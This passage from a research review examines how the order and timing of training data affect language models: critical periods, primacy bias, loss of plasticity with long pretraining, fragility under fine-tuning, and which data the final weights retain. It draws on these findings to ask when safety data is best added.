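When the answers matched, however, pretraining had a clear influence. Raising the share of safety questions in post-training from 0 to 60 percent made little difference to results on the dilemmas, and the advantage of early reflections remained. Minder and colleagues also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article about a fifth as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without reflections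 never did. The first model must have retained what it learned about the article in pretraining.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training selects the assistant's character but cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. Their evidence supports this only for the post-training they used, supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations. They did not test whether the early advantage survives reinforcement learning. They note that some developers now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

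## Do language models have a critical period?

The case for putting safety data at the very start of pretraining would be much stronger if language models had a critical period. Early text might make later text harder to learn, leave a trace that ordinary tests miss, or give a lasting advantage that the same text would not give if it came later. Researchers have found some evidence of each effect, but mostly in models with at most a billion parameters. The studies that report harm also rarely trained the models they compared on the same amount of later text.

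### Learning English first or second

People who take up a second language after childhood usually learn it less well than those who start early. Young children who stop using their first language can lose it completely, but adults seldom do. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested for both effects in two small models. GPT-2 (137 million parameters) predicts the next token, and RoBERTa (125 million) fills in hidden ones. Each model was trained from random weights on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of German or Finnish, with six passes through each language.

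Some models trained on English and either German or Finnish in alternating batches from the start. Others finished German or Finnish before training on any English. Both groups trained on the same amount of English. The models that started English late did at least as well at it as the others, whereas a human-like critical period would have made them worse. This held for predicting English text, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and comprehension tasks after fine-tuning. When training included 48 passes through each language, the late group started English much later, and the two groups performed almost equally well by the end.

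Models trained only on English did best, but their training included twice as much English, so their lead doesn't show that learning another language first did any harm.

Learning a language first did not protect it from being forgotten either. Models trained first on English forgot almost all of it once training switched to German or Finnish, unless the researchers kept training them on English as well. Even 48 passes through the first-language data did not prevent the loss.

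Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate and used a new optimizer when the language changed, which they acknowledge may have raised plasticity artificially. In Pawlak's image networks, resetting the learning rate closed most of the gap that early blur had left. Constantinescu's study is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn a new language well after a restart, but weak evidence about how well a model learns text introduced late in a single run with a falling learning rate.

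Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, ran a similar test on speech. They trained HuBERT, a speech model, on Japanese or French for 5,000 to 120,000 steps, then on English for 120,000 more. More training on the first language generally left the model as good or better at telling English sounds apart, which is the opposite of a critical period effect. But every model that started on another language did worse than one trained only on English for 120,000 steps.

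Lasting harm could explain this shortfall at the same amount of English, but so could the training method. HuBERT learns by predicting labels derived from an earlier model's representation of each sound. For the late learners of English, that earlier model had been trained only on Japanese or French, so its labels may have suited English poorly. Poor labels would also explain why the shortfall was largest after the least first-language training, since a barely trained model should produce the worst ones.

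### A critical period made on purpose

Constantinescu and colleagues also tried to produce a critical period. Before some models began English, they added a penalty called elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that matter most for the first language. In its usual form, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{English}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

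Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of first-language training, $F_i$ is its Fisher information on the first language, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for moving a weight with a Fisher information of 100 is a hundred times the penalty for moving one with a Fisher information of 1 by the same distance.

With the penalty, the models showed both human effects. They kept part of their first language and ended up much worse at English. Their English levelled off early and was not much better after 48 passes, so the penalty limited how much they could learn as well as how fast. A penalty strong enough to fully preserve the first language raised the English loss by about 1.5, while a weak one let the first language fade.

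A language model can therefore have a critical period, but in this case the researchers had to build it in. A falling learning rate also restricts later learning, but it shrinks updates to all weights alike, whether or not early data made them important.

### A gap that outlasts later training

Harwani and Zheng did find lasting harm. They measured primacy bias, which is the lasting gap between models that began on other data and models that began on the target. Their first tests used small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters or pictures of clothing. For 30,000 steps, one network in each pair learned the correct labels while the other learned random ones. Both then trained for another 120,000 steps, with correct labels in three steps out of four and a new set of random labels in the fourth. Narrow networks that had begun with random labels stayed clearly less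 accurate than their counterparts. The gap was much smaller in wider networks and almost zero in the widest.

By the end, the networks had forgotten most of the random labels they had learned first, but the harm remained. To look for a cause, Harwani and Zheng compared the units that responded most strongly to the random-label data after the first phase with those that responded most strongly to the target data at the end. The overlap between the two sets was generally smaller in wider networks, as was the gap. Harwani and Zheng suggest that a wide network can leave its early units alone and use others for the new task, while a narrow one must repurpose units that have become hard to change. The evidence is only correlational, and the overlap rose again in larger networks under the strictest definition of a strong response.

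They then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained some on English for the first half and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all the models got three parts English to one part of the other corpus. At every size, the models that started on another corpus finished with clearly higher English loss. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the difference. Harwani and Zheng report that the effect persisted when they reversed the order, with English first and the other corpus as the later target.

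### Why the gap persisted at a billion parameters

The image results suggest that the gap should have faded in the largest language models, but it didn't. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to having given larger models more data and more training. On their account, the gap depends on a model's capacity relative to what it has to learn, so a billion-parameter model with a large corpus can be as short of capacity as a small model with a small one. In the image experiments, the task stayed the same as the networks grew.

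The published training settings do not fit this explanation well. The table shows how much text each model processed, counting any repeats.

| Parameters | Training steps | Text processed | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18,000 | 295 million bytes | 2.9 |
| 500 million | 54,000 | 885 million bytes | 1.8 |
| 1 billion | 86,000 | 1.41 billion bytes | 1.4 |

The largest model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest but processed less than five times as much text. It had more capacity for each byte, yet the gap remained. All three models also processed very little text for their size. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and a token of English is usually several bytes. These models may have lacked enough training rather than enough capacity.

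Much of the gap between models that began on English and those that began on another corpus could come from the latter seeing less English, rather than from seeing it later. At 1 billion parameters, a model that began on English trained on it for 75,250 steps in all, while one that began on another corpus trained on it for 32,250. Harwani and Zheng judged that each half of training was enough for convergence, in which case the extra English would hardly matter. But a model that has processed half a byte of English per parameter would probably still improve with more. Constantinescu and colleagues gave their early and late learners equal amounts of English, at least 26 tokens per parameter, and found no such gap, although they also restarted the learning rate.

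Even if a gap remained when the models got equal amounts of data, this design would not establish a critical period, because no model got the other data in the middle of its English training.

### Mixing in later data from the start

Harwani and Zheng's remedy, which they call Exposure Therapy, is to mix some of the later data in throughout training. They set aside a fixed tenth of the English corpus, and each step had a 30 percent chance of using a batch from this set instead of the scheduled one. The total number of steps stayed the same. In every test at 1 billion parameters, this lowered the English loss of models that had started training on another corpus. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the other corpus.

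Larger models may need less mixing. In a test with small text classifiers, those with the least capacity needed 20 to 30 percent target data in the mix to reach 90 percent of the accuracy of a model that had started training on the target data, while those with plenty of capacity needed little or none.

However, the method again changed the dose, raising the amount of English from 32,250 steps to about 48,400 in the 1-billion-parameter models that began on another corpus. It also ran through both halves of training, so the main test cannot show that early mixing caused the result. A smaller test, with English first, isolates early mixing better because the second half contained only the later corpus, and the method changed the balance of data only in the first half. In that test, early mixing made little difference to how well the models learned code or mathematics, but it still helped with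 German and Finnish, which share less with English.

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested mixing on a larger scale. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. When the same specialist text also made up a few percent of the pretraining data, the final loss on unseen text of that kind was up to 2 percent lower. Adding general text to the fine-tuning stage did not close the gap.

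The benefit of early exposure grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters, even though the specialist dataset stayed the same. If lack of capacity were the main problem, larger models should have gained less. Baek and colleagues think the cause is overfitting, because larger models memorise a small dataset more readily during fine-tuning. Early exposure leaves the model with less to learn from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can stop sooner.

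With only 30 million tokens of music, however, adding the music over the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than mixing it in from the start. The late mixture was 1 percent music, or 200 million tokens counting repeats. One of the early mixtures contained the same amount, spread at 0.1 percent over the full 200 billion tokens. This is a single comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with a critical period for that kind of data.

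In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) split a fixed set of music text between pretraining and post-training in varying proportions, so that each 135-million-parameter model saw all of it exactly once. They mixed the pretraining share into about 10 billion tokens of web text. After post-training, they fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Moving more of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry fine-tuning.

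In a related experiment, post-training on music continued until it brought no further improvement. Models with and without early exposure then had nearly the same music loss, and the difference appeared only after fine-tuning on chemistry.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a deep linear network. Suppose a feature is useful only for music, with strength $\beta$ in the music data and no role in the web text. If music makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength is $\alpha\beta$, so even a small share can be enough for the network to learn it. Later training on chemistry leaves the feature intact because chemistry does not use it. Without early exposure, the feature's strength is zero after pretraining and stays there, so post-training has to alter shared features, which the chemistry training then overwrites. In a real network, an unused feature may be weak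 rather than absent, so post-training could probably still build it, but more slowly.

These results suggest putting some of the safety data that would otherwise arrive late into pretraining and keeping the rest for post-training. Safe behaviour would then probably last longer under fine-tuning, even if the model looks no safer beforehand. But Feng and colleagues spread the early share throughout pretraining, so their result does not show that it has to begin with the first token. Their equal-dose test also used music rather than safety data.

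### Traces of a forgotten language

Early data can also leave traces that don't show up in a model's final scores. *Lost but not erased* describes speech recognition models that imitate international adoptees, who lose their birth language and grow up speaking another. In one case, the researchers trained a 109-million-parameter model on German for 8,400 updates, then switched it abruptly to French. They left out the usual late decay of the learning rate so that early features would not be preserved just because the updates had become small.

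Within 4,000 updates, the model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9 percent, barely above the 25.4 percent it scored without usable audio. Its accuracy on French reached 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates, even though that model had 8,400 more French updates.

To look for traces of German, the researchers ran 500 German recordings through each model and compared which recordings each represented as similar. In the lowest four of the twelve encoder layers, the model switched from German to French stayed closer to a German-only model than a French-only model was. This difference stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates on French. But a model that had started on English showed almost as large a trace, so much of the trace may reflect sounds that English and German share.

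Relearning gave clearer evidence of a trace specific to German. The switched model reached 70 percent accuracy in German in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8 percent fewer than the model that had started on English. Swapping the lowest layers with those of a French-only model reduced this advantage more than swapping any other group of layers.

On average, the trace peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language, then slowly declined with longer exposure. No model was given German in the middle of its French training, so it is unclear whether the trace depends on early exposure. But the result does show that two models with equal scores can respond differently to the same later training. By analogy, a model could appear to have lost a harmful behavior learned from its early data and still relearn it faster than a model that never had it.

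### Abstract data that helps most when it comes first

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting benefit from training on data that contains no natural language. Each example is a list of instructions to put a symbol on a stack or remove the top one, and the model has to predict what remains. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", for instance, the stack holds A and C. The researchers trained a model with 135 million parameters briefly on this task, then on 2.7 billion tokens of educational web text, and finally fine-tuned it on questions that require combining several facts.

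The table gives scores out of 100 on three sets of such questions. Each score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Stack training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Before language | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| After language, same learning rate | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| After language, a third of that rate | 36.0 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
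| After language, a tenth of that rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

Shinnick and colleagues also tried inserting the stack task 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through language pretraining, which helped less than starting with it. The amount of stack data was the same each time, so it cannot explain the difference. The model that started with the task also scored higher at every checkpoint they tested during language pretraining.

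The early training did not improve how well the model predicted ordinary text, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the benefit. The gains were concentrated on questions where each step depends on the answer to the one before. They disappeared when the researchers changed the rule so that the oldest symbol came off first, as in a queue, so the model had apparently learned something specific about keeping track of a changing state. Constantinescu and colleagues saw a possible hint of the same effect in models that began on the programming language Java, which did better on English grammar than models that began on most natural languages. They warn that such differences could be noise.

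This is the strongest evidence here for an early window, but the learning rate could still explain part of it. The stack phase had its own optimizer and schedule, while the language schedule paused and then resumed where it had stopped. When the stack phase came later, less language training remained to repair any damage, and that training used lower learning rates. Judging by the scores for late training at the original rate, the damage could be severe. At a tenth of that rate the damage was small, but the model may also have learned little about stacks.

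The benefit may not carry over to safety data either. Keeping track of a changing state is a basic skill, while learning which requests to refuse may be closer to the relabelling that image networks could still learn late in training. The experiments also covered only models of 135 million and 360 million parameters, and the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA disappeared in the larger one.

### What would settle the question

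The most basic requirement for testing whether language models have a critical period is that every model trains on the same amount of the later language. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on one of 15 first languages and introduced English at different steps. They tested grammar by putting a first-language translation before each English sentence. The later English was introduced, the less the translation helped the model choose correct grammar, while interference from grammatically distant first languages persisted. The first language may have become entrenched, but the models that started English later also trained on less of it, and poor English alone might produce the same pattern.

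A better experiment would give every model the same amount of the text under study, in a single block at the start, in the middle or near the end of pretraining. Each model would then get the same long stretch of further training, and researchers would compare the models' scores only after the scores had levelled off.

The researchers would also need to vary the learning rate after each block, including raising it back to its peak, and check that a higher rate did not erase other abilities. They should also control the size of the weights. Harwani and Zheng's models had normalisation layers and no weight decay, so their effective learning rate may have fallen as the weights grew, even though the nominal rate stayed constant.

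Finally, the models should have more than a few billion parameters and train on at least 20 tokens per parameter. Existing results conflict on the effect of size, since harm shrank in wider image networks but the benefit of early mixing grew in larger language models. At 20 tokens per parameter, one run of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 140 billion tokens, and the experiment would need a run for every combination of position and learning rate, plus repeats to measure random variation. It should also include a relearning test, because the forgotten-language models differed by only a tenth of a percentage point until the researchers taught them German again.

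## Do language models become harder to change as pretraining goes on?

The harm that Harwani and Zheng measured depended on which data came first. Loss of plasticity would be more general, because a model could become harder to change simply by training for a long time. If so, safety data added late should have less effect, and safe behaviour that the model has already learned should be harder to remove. These two predictions need separate tests, because a model could become worse at learning new things and still forget old ones more easily.

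### Learning Vietnamese after hundreds of billions of tokens

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested models' ability to learn most directly. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each cycle had 5 billion tokens per language, 40 billion in total, and training ran for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and summed its loss over that training. The learning rate returned to the same constant value for every language, so a falling learning rate cannot explain any decline in the ability to learn.

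At first, more training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The summed loss fell by 0.5 percent in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5 percent in the largest. Eventually, models of every size got worse at learning it. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle on, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh.

Seven cycles total 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 for each of the 83 million parameters. That is 170 times the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The 83 million excludes the embeddings, the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers. With those included, the model has 211 million parameters, and the ratio is about 1,300 tokens per parameter.

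The effect was also small. In the three models where Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared all eight languages, the choice of language just before the Vietnamese test changed the summed loss by up to 2 percent, which was often large enough to hide the loss of plasticity. After a reversal, a model can still learn at least as well as it did at the start. The 27-million-parameter model scored best after about 80 billion tokens, and its score became worse than after the first cycle only at 320 billion.

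Ordinary pretraining mixes its sources instead of switching abruptly between them, so the researchers also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three still lost plasticity eventually. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion under abrupt switching. Abrupt switches may therefore speed up the decline, but they are not necessary for it, at least in very small models.

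The cause remains unclear. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after the fifth cycle with no such increase in inactive units. The weights tended to grow, which may have lowered the effective learning rate. But in the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after performance had begun to decline.

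### When the decline begins in larger models

To predict the onset of the decline from model size, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran extra Vietnamese tests within the cycles, smoothed the results and took the lowest point of each curve. They then fitted a power law:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{\,0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of non-embedding parameters, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. The table gives these onsets in tokens per parameter. The last two rows are extrapolations.

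| Parameters without embeddings | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 590 billion | 1,900 |
| 1 billion (predicted) | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
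| 7 billion (predicted) | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times as many parameters can train on only 6.7 times as many tokens before it starts to decline. Larger models would therefore start to decline after fewer tokens per parameter. This is uncertain because the exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and was fitted to only eight scattered points. The data do not rule out an exponent of 1, which would make the number of tokens per parameter the same at every size.

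Some commercial models may already be past the predicted onset. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, while the law predicts a decline after about 10 trillion for a model of that size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the predicted onset is about 60 trillion tokens, although such a model is more than 200 times the size of the largest one in the study. If the law holds, small models with unusually long pretraining are the most likely to resist late safety data.

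### Models that forget more after longer pretraining

Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on the same conversations. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on several standard benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter models they tested showed no such drop with up to 3 trillion tokens.

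These results roughly fit the power law, which predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion parameters. But the two studies measured different things. The Vietnamese test measures only how well a model learns something new, while a fine-tuned model can do badly either because it failed to learn the new task or because it lost earlier abilities. Even a poor score for following instructions could reflect lost knowledge, since a good answer requires both knowledge and the ability to follow instructions.

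When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on image tasks, but fine-tuning also did more damage to its scores on text. On a test of physical common sense, the damage was large enough that the model with more pretraining ended up scoring worse than the one with less.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the final weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer.

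Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. It moved the weights about equally far in all the models, so longer pretraining had not made the weights harder to move. But the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text.

A lower learning rate can limit the damage, but it can also keep the model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues therefore chose the best rate for each new task and repeated the comparison on six tasks with a 30-million-parameter model. Very long pretraining eventually made the model worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, a sign of forgetting, but worse at the new task itself on only two.

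### Why extra features can make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues explain this fragility with a two-layer linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues analysed. Because such a network learns its strongest features first, longer training adds weaker and weaker ones. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ reduces the squared error by $\sigma^2$. It also gives noise in the weights another way to affect the output, because noise in one layer passes through the feature's weights in the other. With $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\gamma^2$ on every weight, learning the feature changes the expected error after the noise by

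$$\underbrace{2d\gamma^2\sigma}_{\text{extra damage from noise}} - \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{benefit of the feature}}$$

Learning a feature makes the noisy network worse if the feature's strength, $\sigma$, is less than $2d\gamma^2$. With 100 inputs and a noise variance of 0.0025, that threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the error and the noise adds back 1, so the noisy network improves. A feature of strength 0.2 removes only 0.04 and the noise adds back 0.1, so the noisy network gets worse. The network without noise improves with every feature it learns, but after a certain point each new feature makes the noisy network worse.

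Springer and colleagues derive a similar result for fine-tuning, where the weight changes are not random noise, when the new task needs the features at sufficiently different strengths. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values delays the damage, but the model then learns the new task less well.

This counts against the idea that long pretraining would protect safe behaviour. If a model learns to refuse dangerous requests early in pretraining, later fine-tuning can damage that behaviour, and more pretraining could make the damage worse. The TinyLlama experiment by Ji and colleagues gives similar evidence, since safety training wore off faster after longer pretraining, although the safety training there came after pretraining.

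### Learning-rate decay and weight decay

Some of the fragility may come from lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that lowering the rate raises the curvature of the loss around the pretrained weights, and that higher curvature makes a model forget more during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their controlled runs, so those runs cannot show how much fragility would build up at a constant rate. Curvature is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues measured more damage from large changes to the weights than the curvature predicts.

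Keeping the learning rate high is one possible remedy. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured the benefit as an average over instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge, which doesn't show whether the models learned more from fine-tuning or forgot less.

Weight decay also affects how well a model adapts. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Within a reasonable range, more weight decay than the usual setting of 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best setting for reasoning tasks was 1.0.

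The base model's loss did not always reflect this advantage. Three versions of one model, each trained on 140 tokens per parameter, had losses of 2.609 with the usual weight decay, 2.621 with three times as much and 2.706 with ten times as much. A developer would normally choose the first, but the other two did noticeably better at reasoning after fine-tuning. Models that adapted better sometimes also lost more of their earlier abilities.

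Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so a higher value might have delayed the decline they found. Han and colleagues did not test this. They trained one type of model for two lengths of time, but the longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of training length.

They also tested safety training by fine-tuning each model on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scoring its answers to 100 harmful requests. Higher weight decay during pretraining improved these scores too. The same safety data can therefore affect two models differently if their weight decay differed, even when they were pretrained on the same text for equally long.

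### Code introduced early or late

In the code experiment by Liu and colleagues, a mixture with 80 percent code worked best when code was introduced at the earliest point tested, but did much worse than one with 10 percent code when it was introduced at the latest. A developer who adds specialised data late in a run therefore cannot simply copy the mixture that works best early. The models had 70 and 160 million parameters, and the researchers measured their loss on new Python code after fine-tuning them on 5,000 Python examples.

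Liu and colleagues also tested whether raising the share of code could make up for a later start, and found that it could not. Results got worse down the rows of the following table, even though the total amount of code increased. The last column gives a rough estimate of how much the code could change the model, weighting each token by the learning rate at that point in the schedule.

| Code starts after | Share of code | Total code | Code weighted by learning rate |
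|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion | 1.5 billion |

By this estimate, the code had only half as much influence with the latest start as with the earliest, which could explain the worse result without any loss of plasticity. The estimates in the first two rows are almost equal, so the schedule explains the difference between their results less easily. Loss of plasticity could have contributed in the smaller model, which has about 19 million parameters without embeddings. Each run lasted 128 billion tokens, and the power law predicts a decline after about 70 billion tokens at that size. For the larger model, which has about 85 million parameters, it predicts a decline after more than 200 billion.

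The same problem affects a comparison between mixing in code early and switching entirely to code later. Liu and colleagues trained some models on 20 percent code starting at about 13 billion tokens, and others on only code starting at 83 billion. The early mixture contained about half as much code but gave a lower loss on Python after fine-tuning, 2.13 compared with 2.22 in the 160-million-parameter models. Models trained on it also predicted ordinary web text better. But when the code is weighted by learning rate, the early mixture had about twice as much, and the late models also lost the benefit of continued training on general text.

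### How far the data is from ordinary text

Liu and colleagues recommend starting midtraining earlier when the post-training data is less like ordinary text, because a model has to change more to learn unfamiliar material and should start while it is still easy to change.

The researchers tested five kinds of midtraining data and measured how similar the datasets were by comparing how often each token appeared in them. Midtraining helped most when its data was much closer to the later fine-tuning data than ordinary web text was. In a model with 1 billion parameters, adding code lowered the loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, and adding mathematics lowered the loss on school maths problems from 0.94 to 0.85. No mixture made much difference when the fine-tuning data was 1,000 example conversations with an assistant, where the best one lowered the loss from 3.316 to 3.310.

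This does not show directly that distance determines the best starting point, because Liu and colleagues systematically varied the timing only for code. They also introduced the five kinds of data at different points to avoid repeating text. Code started after about 13 billion tokens, mathematics after 42 billion, and the other three kinds, including instructions, after 84 billion. The instruction data may have helped so little because it came late and made up only 5 percent of the mixture.

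The measure of distance is also a poor fit for safety data. Very few web pages contain a polite refusal to explain how to make a weapon, but a refusal uses mostly ordinary English words. Its token frequencies would therefore resemble those of web text, and an early start would seem unnecessary. A measure for safety data would have to compare the function of the texts as well as their words.

### Measuring behaviour instead of loss

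For most models, loss of plasticity is a weak reason to add safety data early. The measured decline is small, it starts after far more training than the usual rule of thumb recommends, and the learning rate and weight decay can also change how well a model adapts. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents greatly changed a base model's behaviour even when added at the very end of training. But that model had trained on only about 80 tokens per parameter, so the result may not apply to a small model trained on trillions of tokens.

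A bigger problem is that these studies mostly measured how well models predict text or perform ordinary tasks, and behaviour may respond differently. The Vietnamese test lasted for 5 billion tokens, while 164 examples were enough to reverse a model's apparent motive in the crew-choice experiment. A slight rise in summed loss is weak evidence of whether a model would learn to refuse from a few thousand examples.

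A direct test would use checkpoints from one long run, for example at 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter. Researchers would lower the learning rate in the same way for each checkpoint, then train them all on the same safety data. They would measure how often each model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. They would then fine-tune every model in the same way on benign data and measure both rates again to see how much of the safe behaviour remained.

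That would test the effect of introducing safety data after different amounts of pretraining. To find out whether longer pretraining protects or weakens behaviour learned early, researchers would also need to train models on the same early safety data, followed by different amounts of ordinary text. The models should behave equally safely before fine-tuning begins, since otherwise one model's safe behaviour could look more durable only because that model started out safer.

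None of these studies ran both tests. Ji and colleagues came closest with TinyLlama, but they compared only two lengths of pretraining and added the safety data afterwards. Han and colleagues measured harmful answers, but they varied weight decay instead of the length of pretraining.

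## Does data seen last count for more?

Each training batch adjusts the weights to fit its own data and partly overwrites what earlier batches did, so safety data seen at the start of pretraining is exposed to the most overwriting. This puts early safety data at a disadvantage even in a network with no critical period and no loss of plasticity. But data seen when the learning rate is very low hardly changes the weights, so the last data does not always count most.

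### The share of each sample in one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and each training sample is a number $x_k$. If the loss on a sample is $\frac{1}{2}(w - x_k)^2$, its gradient is $w - x_k$, and one training step gives

$$w_k = w_{k-1} - \eta_k\,(w_{k-1} - x_k) = (1-\eta_k)\,w_{k-1} + \eta_k\,x_k$$

Each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta_k$ of the old weight and adds a fraction $\eta_k$ of the new sample. After $n$ steps, a sample's share of the final weight is its own learning rate times the fractions that all later steps kept:

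$$c_k = \eta_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} (1-\eta_j)$$

The table shows these shares for a run of ten steps. The learning rate stays at 0.1 in the first schedule and falls linearly from 0.1 to 0.01 in the second. In the third, it stays at 0.1 for seven steps and then falls to 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025, much like a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule.

| Sample | Constant rate | Linear decay | Late decay |
|---|---|---|---|
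| 1st | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 4th | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| 7th | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| 8th | 0.081 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| 10th | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Starting weight | 0.349 | 0.565 | 0.410 |

At a constant learning rate, the last sample counts 2.6 times as much as the first. With linear decay, the first counts six times as much as the last. With late decay, the sample just before the rate begins to fall counts most.

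The reversal under linear decay is so complete partly because the run is short. When the rate falls linearly to zero over $n$ steps from a peak of $\eta_0$, the most influential sample arrives when a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{\eta_0 n}$ of the run remains. With a peak of 0.1, 32 percent of a 100-step run remains at that point, but only 3 percent of a 10,000-step run, so in a long run the data that counts most comes shortly before the end.

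A real network has many weights, and later data overwrites what the network learned from earlier data only where both affect the same weights. In Feng and colleagues' linear model, a feature learned from music survived training on chemistry because the chemistry data did not use that feature. Similarly, text in which an assistant helps with dangerous requests should weaken a model's habit of refusing them much faster than text about gardening would.

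### Testing a finished model on its own training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, applied the same formula to AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. In AdamW, weight decay ($\lambda$) is what shrinks earlier contributions, so the share of update $i$ in the final weights is

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} (1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

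With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, the final weights mostly reflect the last 10,000 or so updates. In real models, the formula alone overestimated the influence of early updates. Bergsma and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the formula by a power of the fraction of training already completed. They think early updates lose some of their effect because the loss surface shifts as the weights change.

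Researchers measured a finished model's loss on each batch of its training data, in the original order, to see which data it had retained best. They then tested whether the best-retained positions were also the best places for special data. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, and put 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The learning rate dropped to 1 percent of its peak after 70 percent of training.

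The best place for the code was just before the drop, which was also where the finished model had the lowest loss on its training data. A developer watching the ordinary training loss would have placed the code later, because that loss fell quickly after the drop.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* explains the rapid fall by analogy to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the model moves downstream but keeps bouncing between the valley's sides, which keeps the loss high. Lowering the rate lets it settle to the bottom and reveals progress it had already made. The loss can therefore fall fastest when the model is learning little from the current data.

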